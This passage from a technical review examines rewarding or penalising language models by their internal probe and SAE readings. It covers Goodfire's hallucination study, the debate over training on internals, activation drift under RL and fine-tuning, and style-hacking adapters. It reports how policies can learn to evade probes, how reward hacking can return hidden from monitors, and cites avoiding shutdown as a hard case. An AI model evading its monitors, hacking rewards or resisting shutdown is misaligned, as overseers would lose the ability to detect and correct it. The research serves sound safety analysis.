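
Nearly all these results also depend on Gemini, which labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers with the same instructions and tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes will have learned to accept it too, the policy will have learned to write it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 of Gemini's verdicts by hand during the project, repeating the web searches. This makes large errors in the original data unlikely, but an error that training makes more common might be rare in a random sample.

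Tom McGrath, an author of the study and Goodfire's chief scientist, defended the use of Gemini in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He argued that to fool both the probe and the check, the policy would need some internal model of what a smarter system with web search would find, which he considers implausible. This is a good argument against a policy fooling the two separately, but a weaker one against mistakes they share. The probes were trained to reproduce Gemini's verdicts, so a policy that learns what the probes reward also learns Gemini's mistakes.

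McGrath also said that when they trained the model too hard, it became "a bit incoherent", so they stopped. He said the incoherence came first, and that he never saw the policy subvert the probes. But if nonsensical repairs earned high readings, the probes' labels were already wrong for those texts, whether or not that counts as subversion. If the readings fell, some other part of the training caused the incoherence. Either way, the 360 steps are weak evidence of what a longer run would do to the labels.

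### Why these probes held up better

The hallucination study and the Countdown experiment differ in several ways that could explain their different outcomes.

| | Countdown, probe as whole reward | Hallucination study |
|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 55% (run A) or 29% (run B) of first answers right | 17% of flagged claims repaired |
| Reading model | Reloaded from the policy each round | Frozen |
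| Other parts of the reward | None | Judgements of legibility and substance |
| Highest rewarded reading | 1 | 0.95 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Success after training | 24% or 7% | 52% |

Whether a probe stays accurate seems to depend on whether the wanted behaviour is easier to learn than the alternatives. Being easy to find is not enough, since the Countdown policies could easily find right answers and still moved away from them. In Countdown, one template raised the probe's reading on every puzzle, while the arithmetic was different each time. A retraction is also close to a template, because a sentence that names the claim and admits doubt will do for almost any hallucination. But here the template is the wanted behaviour, so a policy that learns it raises the reading and also makes the label true.

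Corrections are a harder test because the policy needs to know the right fact. They improved much less, to 16.5% of flagged claims. A fluent correction that states a false fact might also fool a probe.

The correction probe had better training data for resisting this than the Countdown probe did. Of the 514,000 graded corrections collected for it, 73% had failed to fix the mistake, so its data included many repairs that looked like corrections but didn't work. The Countdown probe's data included few solutions that were neat but wrong. The probes also ranked repairs much better than Gemma did when asked to rate them in words. When the probes were used to choose the best of 256 repairs by the untrained model, 34% of the claims were fixed, compared with 22% when Gemma's ratings were used. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more than it had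 before training.

The KL penalty may matter as much as any of this. If the two training programs apply the penalty in the same way, then with a penalty weight of 0.02, raising the reading by 0.01 multiplies a text's odds at the optimum by exp(0.5), or about 1.6. In the Countdown runs, the factor was about 22,000. The hallucination study weakened its penalty once, by replacing the reference model at step 192, but its policy stayed close to the original. The average KL divergence per token was between 0.013 and 0.015 on claims that Gemini found supported, and between 0.017 and 0.019 on unsupported claims.

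Since the studies differ in all these respects, we can't tell from them which one kept the labels accurate. Repeating the hallucination study with a much weaker penalty, or with the policy as its own reading model, would be more informative than another success under the same conditions. Goodfire's researchers stress the frozen reading model most, but it can't be the only condition that matters, because multiplying the Countdown probe's reading by an exact verifier's score also prevented a collapse.

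### Probes as penalties

Prasad and colleagues rewarded high readings on probes that detect something good. A developer could instead penalise high readings on a probe that detects something bad, such as a made-up claim. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a policy trained this way may learn to evade the probe. If it does, the probe stops tracking what it was meant to detect.

Their figures show how this could happen even if the policy did not learn to evade the probe. Before training, an answer had about 63.5 claims, of which 17.5 were made up. The classification probe flagged 10.9 of these, along with 1.2 claims that were not made up. Suppose a heavy penalty eliminated every flagged claim and changed nothing else. The answer would have 51.4 claims, 6.6 of them made up, so the share of hallucinations would fall from 28% to 13%. This is a real improvement, but the probe's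 recall would fall from 62% to zero, and anyone who relied on it to monitor the policy would wrongly conclude that the policy no longer made anything up.

A probe with 90% precision and 62% recall is therefore better suited to choosing which claims need repair than to serving as a penalty. The hallucination study used the probe to choose claims, which is safer because the policy had nothing to gain by avoiding a flag.

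FAR.AI, a research organisation, published a study of penalties and related designs a few days after Goodfire's paper. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the study showed the probe has to be accurate, because an inaccurate one puts little pressure on the policy to change its behaviour. He said it also found that training fails immediately if the developer uses *backpropagation* through the probe, which calculates exactly how each weight should change to alter the reading. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in the same interview that FAR.AI had found several set-ups in which the policy learned to hide the behaviour.

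Developers can also use a probe to label data before training starts. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the model learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs, each with a preferred answer, and a lie detector could help decide which answer that is. Basic DPO doesn't sample new answers from the policy during training, so it can't find new ones that fool the detector, though the policy can still learn from any mistakes already in the labels. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam suggested that using internals might work with DPO but fail in long reinforcement learning runs, though he gave no results to support this.

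Another approach lets the policy learn the bad behaviour in a part of the network that developers can remove. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used monitors to detect when a model cheated on its training tasks. They confined the weight updates from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, rather than lowering the reward, and deleted those parameters after training. This could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task.

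The policy no longer loses reward when a monitor flags it, so training puts less pressure on it to avoid being flagged. This might also keep a probe's label accurate, but Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors that read text. Removing parameters also changes the activations a probe reads, so the probe would need to be checked again afterwards.

### The dispute over training on internals

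Many AI safety researchers oppose using a model's internals in training, whether as rewards or penalties. Critics call it "the most forbidden technique", a phrase The Cognitive Revolution credits to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. They have criticised Goodfire in particular, partly because they expect it to sell such methods to the companies that build the most capable models.

Critics of training on a model's internals mainly argue that developers should keep the internals as a test. If a developer trains on a model's outputs, its written reasoning can still reveal bad intentions, and if the developer trains on the reasoning too, the activations are still available to check. Once the developer trains on the activations as well, a clean result could mean that the bad behaviour is gone or that the model now represents it differently. Something similar has happened with written reasoning. When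 OpenAI penalised a model for planning to cheat in its reasoning, cheating declined at first but later returned without the visible plans.

Defenders reply that if training makes a linear probe fail, a non-linear probe, a probe for another property, or a new probe trained on the finished model may still work. The hallucination study gives some support for this, because its classification probe stayed accurate while the policy was trained on two other probes. But nothing in the reward pushed against the classification probe. Training a model to appear honest would create pressure to change whatever reveals dishonesty, and several tools might rely on the same information, so they could fail together.

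Defenders also question how much there is to protect, since developers don't yet have lie detectors they trust, and most audits of models depend on other evidence. But that could change quickly, and a developer who has trained on internals by then may find the new tools less useful.

McGrath largely accepts the argument about testing for the most capable models. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his first principle would be not to harm another company's plan to use interpretability as a test. Before training on a leading model's internals, he would want evidence from *auditing games*, in which researchers plant a problem in a model and others try to find it. If the training made the problem harder to find, the method would have failed. These games are a better test than the hallucination study's because auditors can use any tool, not just one probe chosen in advance.

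The two sides also disagree about how much protection a frozen reading model gives. Goodfire's researchers argue that the policy can influence a frozen probe only by writing different text, and that it gets back just one number per text, so fooling the probe is hard and learning the wanted behaviour may be easier. Some critics suspect that reinforcement learning could do wider damage for the same reason. Backpropagation through one probe may damage only that probe, while a policy that learns to write or reason in a way that one probe misses may also evade many others. Neither the hallucination study nor the Countdown experiment measured this, which would require testing several independent probes for the same property before and after training.

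Prasad and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". Their experiment doesn't support this comparison, because with a frozen reading model the policy gets no reward for changing its own representations. It could instead have earned reward by writing text that the frozen model misread, but the success rates suggest that it mostly learned to write good repairs.

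People disagree about whether to retrain the probe during training. A developer who notices that a probe no longer works could fit a new one to the policy's current activations. Opponents warn that doing this every hundred steps pressures the policy to become impossible to probe at all, whereas after training against one fixed probe, a new probe will probably still work. One reply is that if the policy has so far changed its representations only in ways that a new linear probe can follow, it may well continue to do so, and each new probe would then carry the same risk as the last. The hallucination study fitted its probes once, before training, so it did not test retraining.

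A more general defence is that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that nobody has shown why internals should be off limits when outputs aren't. Ordinary reward models already resemble probes, because they typically compute a score from a language model's last layer. Critics answer that training on internals removes the last independent check, which training on outputs leaves in place. They add that developers tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown it to be harmful, so in practice the burden of proof falls on those who are worried.

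People disagree less when they discuss particular cases. One critic's rule is to ask whether the developer has a good reason to think that distorting the feature is harder for the model than giving up the misbehaviour. For hallucinations, the reason could be that a model loses little by admitting doubt. Avoiding shutdown would be a much harder case because it helps a model achieve almost any goal, so a policy under pressure to appear not to do it might find a way around a linear probe rather than stop.

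In a later interview with The Cognitive Revolution, which marked the launch of Goodfire's research platform Silico, Balsam said the company's results were mixed, with policies sometimes evading the probe and sometimes not. He said Goodfire had successfully used this kind of reward shaping on models with up to a trillion parameters, but he gave no figures for how accurate the probes were after training.

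Balsam still advised against using the methods on properties that are critical for alignment, such as deception. In the earlier interview, he said Goodfire was focusing on problems like hallucinations, where the stakes are low and researchers can measure the results carefully. A web search can usually settle whether a court case exists, but developers have no comparable way to check whether a model is being deceptive. If they trained on a deception probe, they would often have little besides other probes with which to check whether it still detected deception.

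## How training changes the activations a feature reads

When a policy is its own reading model, training can raise a feature's average reading through both text shift and activation shift. The shift that training pushes towards depends on how the developer computes the updates, but activations can change even when the updates don't push towards activation shift.

### The two terms of the gradient

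Write a_θ(y) for the feature's reading of text y when the model's weights are θ. For a given prompt, the policy's average reading is

J(θ) = E[a_θ(y)] = Σ π_θ(y) · a_θ(y)

where the sum covers every text the policy could write. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ a_θ(y) · ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) · ∇a_θ(y)

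Since ∇π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y), both sums are averages over the texts the policy writes:

∇J = E[a_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇a_θ(y)]

The first term makes texts with high readings more likely, which is text shift. The second raises the reading of each text without changing its probability, which is activation shift.

Ordinary policy-gradient training estimates only the first term. The training program samples texts, computes their readings and treats each reading as a fixed number, like a score from a human grader. It then raises the probability of the texts with higher readings. A text's reading changes only when the weights change, so comparing samples read with the same weights can't show which weight change would raise it. To include the second term, the developer would have to backpropagate through the feature.

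If the reading model is a frozen copy, as in the hallucination study, the reading doesn't depend on θ, so the second term is zero and the policy gradient is the whole gradient. In the Countdown runs, the reading model changed along with the policy, so the second term existed but the training program left it out.

Leaving it out doesn't keep the readings still. Call the two terms g₁ and g₂. A small step of size η along g₁ changes the average reading by about

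η · (g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂)

The first product, text shift, can't be negative, but the second, activation shift, can have either sign. Activation shift is positive if the weight changes that make high-reading texts more likely also raise readings. This could easily happen, because the same activations feed both the feature and the layers that determine the next word. If an update makes the model write "therefore" more often by strengthening a direction that the feature reads, the feature's reading may rise even on texts written before the update.

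For example, suppose a policy writes two texts equally often, with readings of 0.2 and 0.8, for an average of 0.5. After an update, it writes the second text 60% of the time and both readings are 0.05 higher, so the new average is 0.61. A frozen copy of the old model would give an average of 0.56 on the new mix of texts, so text shift accounts for 0.06 of the increase and activation shift for 0.05.

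### Identical behaviour with different readings

The KL penalty doesn't directly limit how much activations shift. One can change the readings of almost every feature in a model without changing the probability of any text.

A language model passes its activation vector h through a series of blocks, each of which computes something from h and adds the result back. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument with a simplified block:

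F(h) = W_out f(W_in h)

Here f is a non-linear function, and W_in and W_out are weight matrices. Let Q be a rotation, meaning a matrix that preserves lengths and angles, so that its transpose Qᵀ undoes it. (Mathematicians call such a matrix orthogonal, and reflections count too.) Replace h with Qh, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. The new block computes

Q W_out f(W_in Qᵀ Q h) = Q F(h)

The rotation cancels before it reaches f, so f receives the same input as before. Adding the block's output to Qh gives Q(h + F(h)), which is the old result rotated. The next block handles this rotated input in the same way. If the developer also rotates the vectors that represent the input tokens and undoes the rotation in the matrix that produces the next-token probabilities, the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

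If training changes the activations from h to Qh, a feature that computed w·h + b now computes w·Qh + b, which can be a different quantity. Suppose h has two entries, the first for correctness and the second for a confident tone, and Q is a quarter turn that changes (x, y) to (−y, x). The activations for a correct but hesitant solution then change from (2, 0.5) to (−0.5, 2). A feature that reads the first entry used to measure correctness and now measures lack of a confident tone, although the policy writes the same texts as before.

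The argument requires that rotating activations before they are rescaled between blocks gives the same result as rotating them afterwards. RMSNorm, the usual rescaling method in recent models, divides h by its length (up to a constant). A rotation doesn't change the length, so the order of these two steps doesn't matter. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, which makes the order matter. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that they lose less accuracy when stored with four bits per number. It avoids this problem by first moving the learned factors into the neighbouring weight matrices.

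An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries from each one, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a way to rewrite it. For a single vector with D entries, the formula is

LayerNorm(h) = √D · α ∘ RMSNorm(Mh) + β, with M = I − (1/D) 11ᵀ

where α and β hold learned numbers, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and RMSNorm simply divides by the length. The matrix M does the subtraction. Once M and α are part of the neighbouring weights, only the division is left, and the rotation argument works again.

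This proves that a model's behaviour doesn't determine a feature's readings, but it doesn't show that training rotates anything. A full rotation would change nearly every weight in the model without increasing reward.

The activations of models that start from different random weights seem to differ mostly by a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. An SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. McCann then fitted a single rotation to one batch of activations from both copies. With this rotation applied, the share of variance the SAE explained came within 0.025 of its share on the original copy. The features were still usable on the other copy, but their values would have been meaningless without the rotation.

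McCann also concludes that the rotations are completely random, but this is hard to reconcile with one of the results. The decoder columns of different copies' SAEs matched closely, with an average cosine above 0.9. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) In a space of 512 dimensions, a random rotation should leave each direction almost at right angles to where it was. In any case, a policy begins reinforcement learning with the weights of its reference model, so its activations are much less likely to differ from that model's.

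### How far reinforcement learning moves activations

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags.

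They trained one SAE for each layer they studied, on activations pooled from all the checkpoints, and used it to read every checkpoint. If they had trained a new SAE for each checkpoint, feature 100 in one would not correspond to feature 100 in the next. The main SAE has 12,288 features, 32 of which are active at a time. They define a feature's *drift* as its average reading at the last checkpoint minus its average at the first.

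The readings came from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Because the text was the same at every checkpoint, drift measures only the shift in activations. But it measures that shift on the prompts, whereas a feature used as a reward would usually be applied to the policy's answers.

The drift was small and concentrated near the output. In the 28-layer model, the largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. About ten features accounted for most of the substantial change at layer 27. The overlap between the sets of features active before and after training (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) fell gradually to 0.716. If each set contains the 32 features active on a prompt, about 27 of them stayed the same.

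Du and colleagues report much larger drifts when they compare different training runs, up to 0.81 for one feature, and don't explain how this fits with a maximum of 0.060. The directions of change were consistent, though, since the main features rose or fell together in every run they list. The SAE also left 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained before training and 54% after, so a change in the unexplained part might not show up in any feature.

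To interpret the drifting features, Du and colleagues looked at the generated tokens on which each was most active. The features that rose were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new reasoning steps. Those that fell were active on the people, objects and units in the problem, and on connecting text. The researchers conclude that training mainly changed formatting.

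These labels were never scored, before or after training. Using one SAE throughout guarantees that a feature has the same direction at each checkpoint, but its meaning could still change. If a direction that marked paragraph breaks came to mark the end of a calculation, its feature number in the SAE would stay the same. A direct check would be to write one label from the original model's activations and another from the trained model's, then score each label on both sets of activations.

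Readings can also drift without any change in the weights. When Du and colleagues put worked examples in the original model's prompt, the resulting shift in its features correlated with the drift from training (0.46). Comparing readings across checkpoints therefore requires the same preceding context as well as the same token.

### The steering test

Du and colleagues also tested what the rising features do by adding the features' directions to the original model's activations at layer 27 and grading its answers in three ways. Judging from their confidence intervals, they used about 120 problems.

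| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steering strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Original, steering strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Original, steering strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Original, steering strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

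At strength 10, the original model used the wrapper about as often as the trained one. Steering with random directions had no comparable peak. This is good evidence that the features, taken together, affect formatting. The gain in answers that were correct in any format amounts to about seven problems, which could be chance. (The abstract says steering recovered about 80% of the gain from training, but by the figures in the table it recovered slightly more than all of it.)

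Du and colleagues didn't steer the trained model in the same way, so the test doesn't show whether training changed the features' effect.

Du and colleagues also looked for features that matter for arithmetic reasoning. Removing this set from the trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Adding the reasoning set to the original model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The set was also active on logic puzzles, but removing it there barely changed the answers. "Reasoning" might therefore describe what activates these features but be too broad a description of what they do, so Du and colleagues limit their claim to arithmetic.

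All these runs rewarded correct answers to maths problems, and the reward did not depend on any feature's reading. The small drift is therefore weak evidence that drift would stay small if a policy were rewarded based on one of the drifting features, especially if training also included the second term of the gradient.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports even smaller changes in a preliminary run on four models that others had trained from base models by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, the activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. The AUROC of a probe for harmful requests, trained on the base model, changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because models that have barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe survives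 change.

Both results make it more likely that the rise in the Countdown probe's reading was mostly due to text shift. They aren't conclusive, because Yeung and Ramaswamy used a smaller model, rewarded the reading itself and applied only a weak penalty.

### SAEs on fine-tuned models

*Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example texts, often moves activations further. Developers usually combine it with reinforcement learning to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Researchers would like to keep using the base model's SAE on the chat model, because training a new SAE takes a lot of compute.

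Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that an SAE trained on a base model often works on the chat version. They replaced the activations in one layer of Mistral-7B's chat version with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The base model's SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, although it needed more active features. The SAE for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning, didn't transfer. Both SAEs failed on a small number of tokens with very large activations, which the researchers excluded from most tests.

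These tests measure reconstruction, so a good result means that the dictionary still contains useful directions, but each direction could be active on different texts than before. Kissane and colleagues didn't test any labels on the chat model. Taras Kutsyk, who studied transfer to models fine-tuned for code and mathematics, was more pessimistic. Kutsyk wrote in a LessWrong comment that unless someone also fine-tunes the SAE, feature activations in the fine-tuned model "essentially do not mean the same thing". Kutsyk gave this as a reason for caution and didn't support it with a test of labels.

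In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which features were active. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model's activations, they changed the text first and then the model. Moving from web text to chat conversations while keeping the base model raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2% to 3%.

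Galichin and colleagues then compared the base and chat models on the same web text. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On those tokens, the sets of active features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.1 to 0.5. Each set has 100 features, so about 18 to 67 features were active in both models. They call this *feature drift* and conclude that fine-tuning makes existing concepts active in new places instead of creating new concepts.

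That result has two possible explanations. If a feature labelled "danger" becomes active on a new token, the chat model may now treat that token as a sign of danger, and the label would still be accurate. Or the feature's direction may now carry other information, and the label would be wrong. Reconstruction quality doesn't show which explanation is correct, and the study doesn't score any natural-language labels.

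Its case study on refusal gives some evidence about the features' effects. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. They made one list from the chat model's activations and another from the base model's, and only five features were in both. They combined each list into a single direction that approximated the one known to control refusal, and removed that direction from the chat model as it answered 100 harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

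So some features that had little to do with harmful requests in the base model help control refusal in the chat model. A label written for the base model could easily miss this role. For example, the label "apologies" might fit a feature that was active on apologies in web text. It would poorly describe the feature's new activity on a request for bomb-making instructions, though it might still predict that an apology will follow. However, the comparison doesn't cleanly measure activation shift, because the chat model received each request in its chat format and the base model received it followed by a line break.

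### Labels carried over without a new test

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did use labels. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, three with 2,000 training examples and one with 50, then read the activations on held-out texts with ready-made SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope 2. The table gives the cosine between the largest SAE's readings at layer 22 before and after fine-tuning.

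| Task | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Handling harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw activations look almost unchanged after training, but the features look very different. This may be partly because a few entries of h are often very large and hardly vary, so they dominate the cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) have a cosine of 0.96, but without the first entry they are at right angles. An SAE's threshold can add to the difference, because a small change in the activations can switch a feature on or off. A high cosine between activations is therefore poor evidence that a particular feature's readings are unchanged.

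To find the features that fine-tuning affected most, Chopra computed the main directions in which the activations had moved, added each one to the original model's activations, and noted which features switched on or off. Chopra took the labels for these features from Neuronpedia and used GPT-5.4-mini to sort them into seven categories, such as code, reasoning and safety.

At layer 22, code was the largest category of features for both the school maths task (five of 20 features) and the sentence task (four of ten), although neither involves programming. Chopra suggests that fine-tuning repurposes code features as general scaffolding, but these counts are small.

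The larger problem is that Chopra carried the labels over from the original model without rescoring them. Fine-tuning may have repurposed a code feature so that "code" no longer describes it. Or the label may have been too narrow from the start, and the feature was always active on brackets and line breaks of any kind. Scoring the same labels on both models would help tell these explanations apart.

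### When a direction moves and the meaning stays

A model can also keep using a concept while the direction that represents it changes. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed features through the pretraining of Pythia-410M and several other small models. They trained a series of SAEs, each initialised from the previous one, so that a feature's direction could change with the model. At each checkpoint, they inspected the contexts that activated a feature most strongly and described its meaning by hand.

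Some features, such as one active on a single word, kept their meaning throughout training. Others changed meaning, or began as noise and gradually came to represent a concept. Even after a feature's meaning had settled, its direction often kept moving for much of the remaining training. People interpreted the features anew each time, which is better than reusing earlier interpretations, but they looked only at the strongest activations and didn't score their descriptions.

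Xu and colleagues updated the SAE as the model changed, while Du and colleagues kept it fixed, so the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same change. If a concept's direction turns slightly, a feature that turns with it keeps its label. A fixed feature starts to miss some examples of the concept, and the drop in its activation looks as though training had suppressed the concept.

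How much a fixed feature degrades depends on how far the activations move and in which direction. If training adds a vector δ to the activations h for some text, a linear probe's score before the final σ, w·h + b, changes by w·δ. A δ of any size leaves the score unchanged if it is orthogonal to w.

### Retesting a probe on successor models

In the main study, Tsatsos measured both the movement and the resulting probe accuracy. The probes detect harmful requests and were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed so that alarming words appear in both safe and harmful requests. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to a chat version of that model and to a *distilled* version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning generated by its larger model R1.

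Tsatsos also computed a "safety direction" for each model, pointing from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones, and measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled | Angle | AUROC on chat | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
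| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. On a second set of 1,974 prompts, from OR-Bench, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Unlike the SAE studies, this study retested a label on the new model, using prompts whose correct classification was already known.

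A simple calculation shows why such a large angle lowers the AUROC so little. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, and their means are d standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the activations in both classes have the same spread in every direction, and training only rotates the direction separating the classes by θ, the distance along the old probe shrinks to d cos θ. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930. Rotating it by 35.1 degrees should lower this to about 0.886. The transferred probe did slightly better, with 0.897.

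For all four distilled models, the transferred probe kept more of the separation than the angle predicts, which is consistent with part of the movement being at right angles to w. The intervals are wide, and Tsatsos treats this as exploratory. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so the change wasn't specific to the concept of harm. A random rotation of the whole space, like those McCann reports between separately trained models, would turn the direction by about 90 degrees and reduce the probe to chance performance.

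Like the ranking test in the hallucination study, AUROC stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. Tsatsos also measured how often the probes, at their default threshold, flagged 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts, so they were already responding partly to the appearance of harm. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. Anyone who uses a probe's scores directly, as a filter or as a reward, would need to recalibrate it after such a change, even if its AUROC had stayed the same.

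## Policies that set feature activations directly

The policies described so far could raise a feature's activation only by writing different text or by changing the weights of the model that computes it. A policy can also steer, using a small trained network to change feature values inside a frozen language model as it writes. Because the model is frozen, the features are the same ones that were labelled, and later layers respond to them as before. But the policy can now activate a feature whatever the text is about, so a label written from activating texts may no longer fit.

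### An adapter trained on preferences

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, developed Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL) to see which features a model comes to rely on when it learns from preferences. They froze the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and added a small network, the *adapter*, at layer 12. For each token, the adapter receives the activation vector h. It computes one number per SAE feature, u = W_a h + b_a, and shrinks it towards zero by a learned threshold τ:

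v = sign(u) · max(|u| − τ, 0)

A positive entry of v turns a feature up, a negative entry turns it down, and a zero leaves it alone. If z holds the SAE's own readings, the later layers receive

h_new = h + W_dec (max(z + v, 0) − z)

The adapter therefore changes h only along the SAE's directions, and no feature's value falls below zero.

Despite its name, the method doesn't sample answers from the policy during training. The adapter learns from UltraFeedback, a fixed collection of prompts with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, for which a reward model supplied the ratings. The loss comes from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model:

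−log σ(β · (ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)) − γ)

Here ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token, and β is a scaling factor. SimPO has no KL penalty, so β is not the weight of one. With the researchers' settings, β = 10 and γ = 5, a model that gives both answers the same ℓ has a loss of 5.0. An added penalty on the total size of v keeps most of its entries at zero.

Training the adapter cut the loss from 6.99 to 2.58 in the smaller model and from 6.09 to 2.46 in the larger one. Fine-tuning all the weights gave a lower loss than the adapter in the smaller model (2.19) but a higher one in the larger model (2.74). The adapter changed an average of 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger.

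Ferrao and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek V3 to sort these features into categories by their Neuronpedia labels. "Style" labels concern punctuation, lists, markup and the like, and "alignment" labels concern honesty, ethics, refusal and similar topics. The researchers also switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the loss again. In the table, the shares with the adapter are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

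| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style share of active features, without and with adapter | 19%, 50% | 12%, 42% |
| Alignment share of active features, without and with adapter | 23%, 13% | 19%, 9% |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Relative to the number of features in each category, style features affected the loss about 37 times as much as alignment features in the smaller model and 5.5 times as much in the larger one. The researchers call this "style-hacking" because the adapter fits the preference data through presentation.

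New adapters trained without the ability to change style features reduced the smaller model's loss only to 3.90. For the larger model, they reduced loss to 2.62, achieving 96% of the original reduction. The larger model's original adapter had used style features disproportionately, even though they were largely unnecessary for reducing loss.

Despite the low loss, the answers were poor. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the larger model's win rate dropped from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 76% to zero. The smaller model's published answers contain stray asterisks and words run together. Without style features, the larger model's win rate recovered to only 5.6%.

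### What the labels add to this result

The conclusion about style depends on DeepSeek having sorted the labels correctly and on the labels describing what the features do when the adapter turns them up.

DeepSeek sorted style features well but alignment features poorly. One of the researchers checked 300 labels per category for each model, and agreed with 27 of the 49 that DeepSeek had called alignment-related for the smaller model and 27 of 51 for the larger. For style, the researcher agreed with 69 of 74 and 23 of 28, respectively. When the researchers recalculated the effects assuming that every wrongly included feature was irrelevant, style features still had a larger effect than alignment features.

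The labels are harder to defend. They had no quality scores and were written from texts that activated the features. Ferrao and colleagues print the smaller model's answers to questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and the music of the 1920s. In all three answers, the feature that the adapter increased most is labelled "legal proceedings and evidence terms". The answers about actors and music contain no legal language.

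The researchers suggest that this feature and one for mathematical notation belong to a "formatting mask" that the adapter applies to any prompt. This describes the features by their effect, which conflicts with the method behind the table, because DeepSeek was told to count subject matter as content, not style. If a "legal" feature really controls formatting, sorting by label could put it in the wrong category. But it may not control formatting, since the adapter changed dozens of features at once and the researchers didn't steer with this one alone.

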